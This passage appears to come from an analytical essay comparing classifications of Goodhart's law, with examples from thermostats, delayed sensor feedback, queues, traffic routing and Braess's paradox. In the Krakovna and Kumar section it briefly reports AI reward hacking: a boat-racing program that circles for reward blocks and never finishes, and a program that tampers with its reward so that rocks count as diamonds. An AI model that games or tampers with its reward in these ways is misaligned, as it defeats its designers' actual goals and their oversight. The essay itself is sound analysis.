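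The four variants leave a gap. The adversarial variant requires an agent with different goals, but agents with the same goal can also get in each other's way. Suppose two controllers with perfect thermometers share a room, and each corrects the whole error it measures. If the room is 2 degrees too cold, each adds 2 degrees, so the room becomes 2 degrees too warm. Both then cool it by 2 degrees, and the cycle repeats. Either controller would work well alone. The failure is causal if one designer installed both, but if two designers installed them independently, none of the four definitions quite fits.

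Manheim has a place for this case among his five kinds of multi-agent failure:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents change the system in ways that others did not expect | Drivers crowd onto the road that an app recommends |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals clash | Two controllers overcorrect the same room |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent picks cases that the victim's model handles badly | A courier proposes only rounds that end near his home |
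| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false data or hides true data | Weckert's cart of phones; ride-hailing drivers who log off |
| Goal co-option | An opponent changes the victim's objective, data or output from inside | A hacker rewrites the depot's scoring rule |

Accidental steering and coordination failure don't require malice. In one of Manheim's models, each agent raises its own variable, and everyone benefits until the total passes a threshold no one can see. If the threshold is 10 and ten agents are at 1 each, the shared benefit is 10. If each agent goes up to 1.1, the benefit becomes a loss of 11, although every agent's metric has improved by 10 percent. He also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

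In a draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wanted the five kinds in this longer list to cover everything without overlapping, but was not sure they met either goal. The paper calls them "conceptually complete", with some limits. For instance, it mostly covers cases with two parties, and it leaves out systems that produce the evidence for their own success, such as crime predictions that send more police to an area, where they then record more crime.

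The kinds seem to overlap. Manheim put the Campbell's law example under goal co-option in the draft, then moved it to adversarial optimisation in the paper.

### Structure, function and randomness

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 proposal from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, replaces the four variants. Mateusz wrote up a colleague's ideas and presented them as a complete categorisation of the causes of Goodhart problems.

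The scheme uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A designer sets an intervention I to influence a target T, and observes T through a measure M, so the basic diagram is I → T → M. Each variable depends on its causes through some function and also has a random influence of its own. The designer can therefore be wrong about three things:

- **Structure**, or which variables affect which. The depot manager who takes ten minutes off every estimate acts as if estimates controlled deliveries.
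- **Function**, or the form of an effect. Three minutes per stop is about right for 20 stops but not for 45.
- **Randomness**, or how the random influences vary. The depot may assume normal errors when a few are enormous.

Mateusz also distinguishes three reasons the designer was wrong. The belief may have been false from the start, it may have become outdated, or the designer's own action may have made it false. Combining the three aspects with these three reasons gives nine classes.

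An appendix places Garrabrant's four variants in the scheme. The regressional variant occurs when the intervention also affects the measure directly, without going through the target. The causal variant is an error of structure, and the extremal variant is a special case of an error of function. In the adversarial variant, the environment has changed since the designer learned about it.

The claim of completeness is true almost by definition. A causal diagram consists only of structure, functions and random influences. Someone who gets all three right, knows what they want and calculates correctly will choose the best available action, so any avoidable failure must come from a mistake in at least one of these five things.

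However, the scheme is a complete list of mistakes about causes, and not all of these are Goodhart effects. Mateusz's examples include the belief that planets move in circles, which did not fail because anyone optimised anything. The scheme is also too narrow in one respect, because Mateusz counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if the designer should have acted differently. Suppose a driver has ten equally fast routes and picks the one with the shortest predicted time. She arrives later than predicted, but she could not have chosen better. Mateusz's definition therefore excludes this case, although it is a textbook regressional effect.

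This classification also treats the adversarial variant too narrowly. If couriers move the map pins before the depot trains its estimator, the estimator learns from false data from the start, so the error doesn't come from a later change in the environment.

Mateusz holds that every Goodhart problem comes from a misunderstanding, but Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that the causal variant requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about wording, because they mean different things by "misunderstanding". In the windmill example, a planner can have a perfect model of today's wind and still lack a model of how windmills slow it. Manheim and Garrabrant count this planner's knowledge of the original relationship as correct, while Mateusz counts the arrow missing from the planner's diagram as a misunderstanding.

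Feedback loops are less of an obstacle than the ban on loops suggests, because one can draw a separate copy of each variable for every minute. Learning is a bigger obstacle, because the scheme assumes that the designer first learns by observation and then acts. Mateusz left continuous learning for later work, so adaptive controllers fall outside the part he worked out.

The scheme handles heavy-tailed noise better than the four variants do, because under the four variants such noise can be classified as either regressional or extremal. Under the scheme, a designer who expects normal errors and gets enormous ones has made an error of randomness.

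### Sorting failures by where they enter a design

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar connected the variants to a classification of AI safety problems. They followed an objective from what the designer wants to what the system does, and looked for the variant that fits each gap along the way.

| Gap | Typical problem | Variant |
|---|---|---|
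| From the designer's wishes to the best objective that the chosen formalism can express | The formalism is too simple | Regressional |
| From that objective to the one the designer wrote down | The system exploits a loophole or causes side effects | Extremal |
| From the written objective to the running code | The system tampers with its own reward | Causal |
| From the code to the system's behaviour | The system behaves unreliably, for instance while exploring | None |

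Their example of a loophole is a boat-racing game in which the program keeps circling to hit the same reward blocks and never finishes the race. Their example of tampering is a game in which a program should deliver diamonds but can change the reward so that it is given for rocks instead.

This mapping sorts failures by origin, which does not always determine their mechanism. For example, route software that can only add up the times for stretches of road cannot represent a left turn that takes a minute longer than a right turn. In Krakovna and Kumar's scheme, this error is regressional because it comes from a limit of the formalism. But the error is systematic, and a search that finds routes full of left turns would make it extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Krakovna and Kumar were also unsure about the boundary between regressional and extremal, and about where the adversarial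 variant belongs, since an adversary can exploit any difference between what the designer wants and what the running code does.

### An accurate reading that arrives late

Delay is a harder test, because the sensor can be perfect. Suppose a valve mixes hot and cold water for a long pipe, and a thermometer at the far end reads the temperature exactly. The water takes d seconds to get there. If x(t) is the deviation from the set temperature at the valve, and the controller adjusts the valve at a rate proportional to the reading, then

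x′(t) = −k·x(t − d),

where k is the gain. Without a delay, any positive gain would bring the deviation smoothly to zero.

With a delay, the controller keeps correcting errors it has already removed. To find the limit, suppose the temperature swings steadily, with x(t) = cos(ωt). The left side is then −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side is −k·cos(ωt − ωd). If ωd = π/2, the right side becomes −k·sin(ωt), and the two sides match when ω = k. Steady swings therefore occur at k·d = π/2. For a delay of 10 seconds, the gain is about 0.157 per second and each swing lasts 40 seconds.

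Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, lists what happens on either side of this limit. The temperature need not swing at all as long as k·d is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Between 1/e and π/2 it swings with shrinking amplitude, and above π/2 the swings grow. For the 10-second pipe, the equation gives these results:

| Gain per second | k·d | Behaviour of the temperature |
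|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | Returns to the set value without overshooting |
| 0.1 | 1 | Swings every 47 seconds, each 78 percent smaller than the last |
| 0.157 | 1.57 | Swings every 40 seconds without shrinking |
| 0.2 | 2 | Swings every 38 seconds, each almost twice as large as the last |

Arguably, this has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. Every reading is accurate for the water that left the valve 10 seconds earlier, no matter how strongly the controller acts. The engineer set the gain too high and could have calculated the limit in advance.

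But the controller needs the current temperature at the valve, and the reading is a proxy for that. If the temperature drifts slowly, a 10-second-old reading is nearly as good as a fresh one. At a gain of 0.157, the reading lags by exactly a quarter of a swing, so its correlation with the current temperature over a full swing is zero. Stronger control made the temperature change too fast for the old reading to be informative.

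This satisfies Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The variant is causal because the problem disappears if someone reads the thermometer without acting on it. The harm is real here, unlike in the well-controlled house, where the correlation disappears because control succeeds. Finding the safe gain still requires control theory, since the causal label contains no information about k or d.

Crowds can produce the same instability. In *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019), customers prefer the shorter queue but act on old information, and past a critical delay the queues swing back and forth indefinitely. Information that is current when people read it can still be out of date by the time they join the queue. *Breaking the Symmetry in Queues with Delayed Information* (2020) gives the example of Disney World visitors who check waiting times in an app, choose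 a ride and then walk to it.

One remedy is to tell customers a weighted sum of a queue's length and its rate of change. If a queue of 20 people grows by 2 a minute and walking there takes 5 minutes, a forecast of 30 is more useful than the current 20. The 2019 paper proves that some weight maximizes the tolerable delay.

### Selfish but honest drivers

When drivers follow an app's advice and jam the recommended road, the failure fits the causal variant because the advice changed the traffic. The time drivers lose in a stable equilibrium is harder to assign to any of the four.

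In Braess's network with the new road, all six drivers can correctly predict that their trips will take 92 minutes. For them, the proxy and the goal still agree perfectly, and the loss comes from an ordinary conflict between individual and common interests. The drivers could count as adversaries under the literal definition, since a city wants short trips for everyone and each driver wants a short trip for himself, but nobody manipulates a metric.

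The new road produces a Goodhart effect only if somebody uses individual savings as a proxy for total savings. The first driver to switch to it saves 2 minutes but adds 26 minutes to the total travel time of all six drivers. A planner who approved the road because each driver's app showed a saving would have relied on a proxy that fails once drivers act on it. Without such a planner, the case is not one of the four variants, though Manheim's account of multi-agent failures can include it.

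### Quiet streets

Suppose a town wants short trips and quiet residential streets, but its routing software minimises only travel time. Maier and colleagues warn that optimising a proxy will cause any loss in a feature the proxy omits if that brings even the smallest gain in the proxy. The software would send 1,000 cars past a school to save each driver one second, or less than 17 minutes in total.

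Manheim and Garrabrant classify a cause that the metric ignores by how that cause behaves. If disturbance to residents varies between routes like random noise, leaving it out only worsens the regressional effect. If it is minor on ordinary routes but serious on the ones a wide search finds, the model is insufficient. If residents hardly notice traffic until it passes some level, there is a change of regime. Krakovna and Kumar would call the disturbance a side effect, which they class as extremal.

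Manheim's later paper supports the opposite view. It excludes systems that never attempt to serve social preferences such as fairness, and calls these more basic failures of design. Quiet streets are a similar case. The software was never designed to account for quiet, so the failure didn't come from optimization pressure.

As with map errors, comparing the fastest routes with random ones shows which view is right. If 10 percent of each group passes through residential streets, the town has forgotten part of its goal. If the share is 40 percent among the fastest routes and still 10 percent among random ones, selecting for speed also selects for those streets, and the effect is extremal. If two routes both take 15 minutes and one passes the school, the software ranks them equally, so the harm comes from the forgotten part of the goal. Krakovna and Kumar would still count that harm as extremal.

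### A sensor that breaks by itself

A sensor that fails for unrelated reasons, like the altimeter on flight 1951, should stay off the list because optimisation did not cause the failure. Mateusz's scheme does include such faults, since the designer's knowledge of the sensor was once correct and then became outdated. That is useful to an engineer who wants to list everything that could go wrong, but less so to someone who wants to know whether weaker optimisation would help, because it mixes faults that optimisation causes with faults that it doesn't.

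A fault that optimisation did not cause can still produce a Goodhart effect if the system selects for it. Suppose a building has a thermometer in each of its 30 rooms, and the boiler responds to the lowest reading. If each thermometer has a 1 percent chance of being stuck at a very low reading, there is a 26 percent chance that a broken one controls the boiler. If the boiler responded to the median reading instead, one stuck thermometer would make almost no difference.
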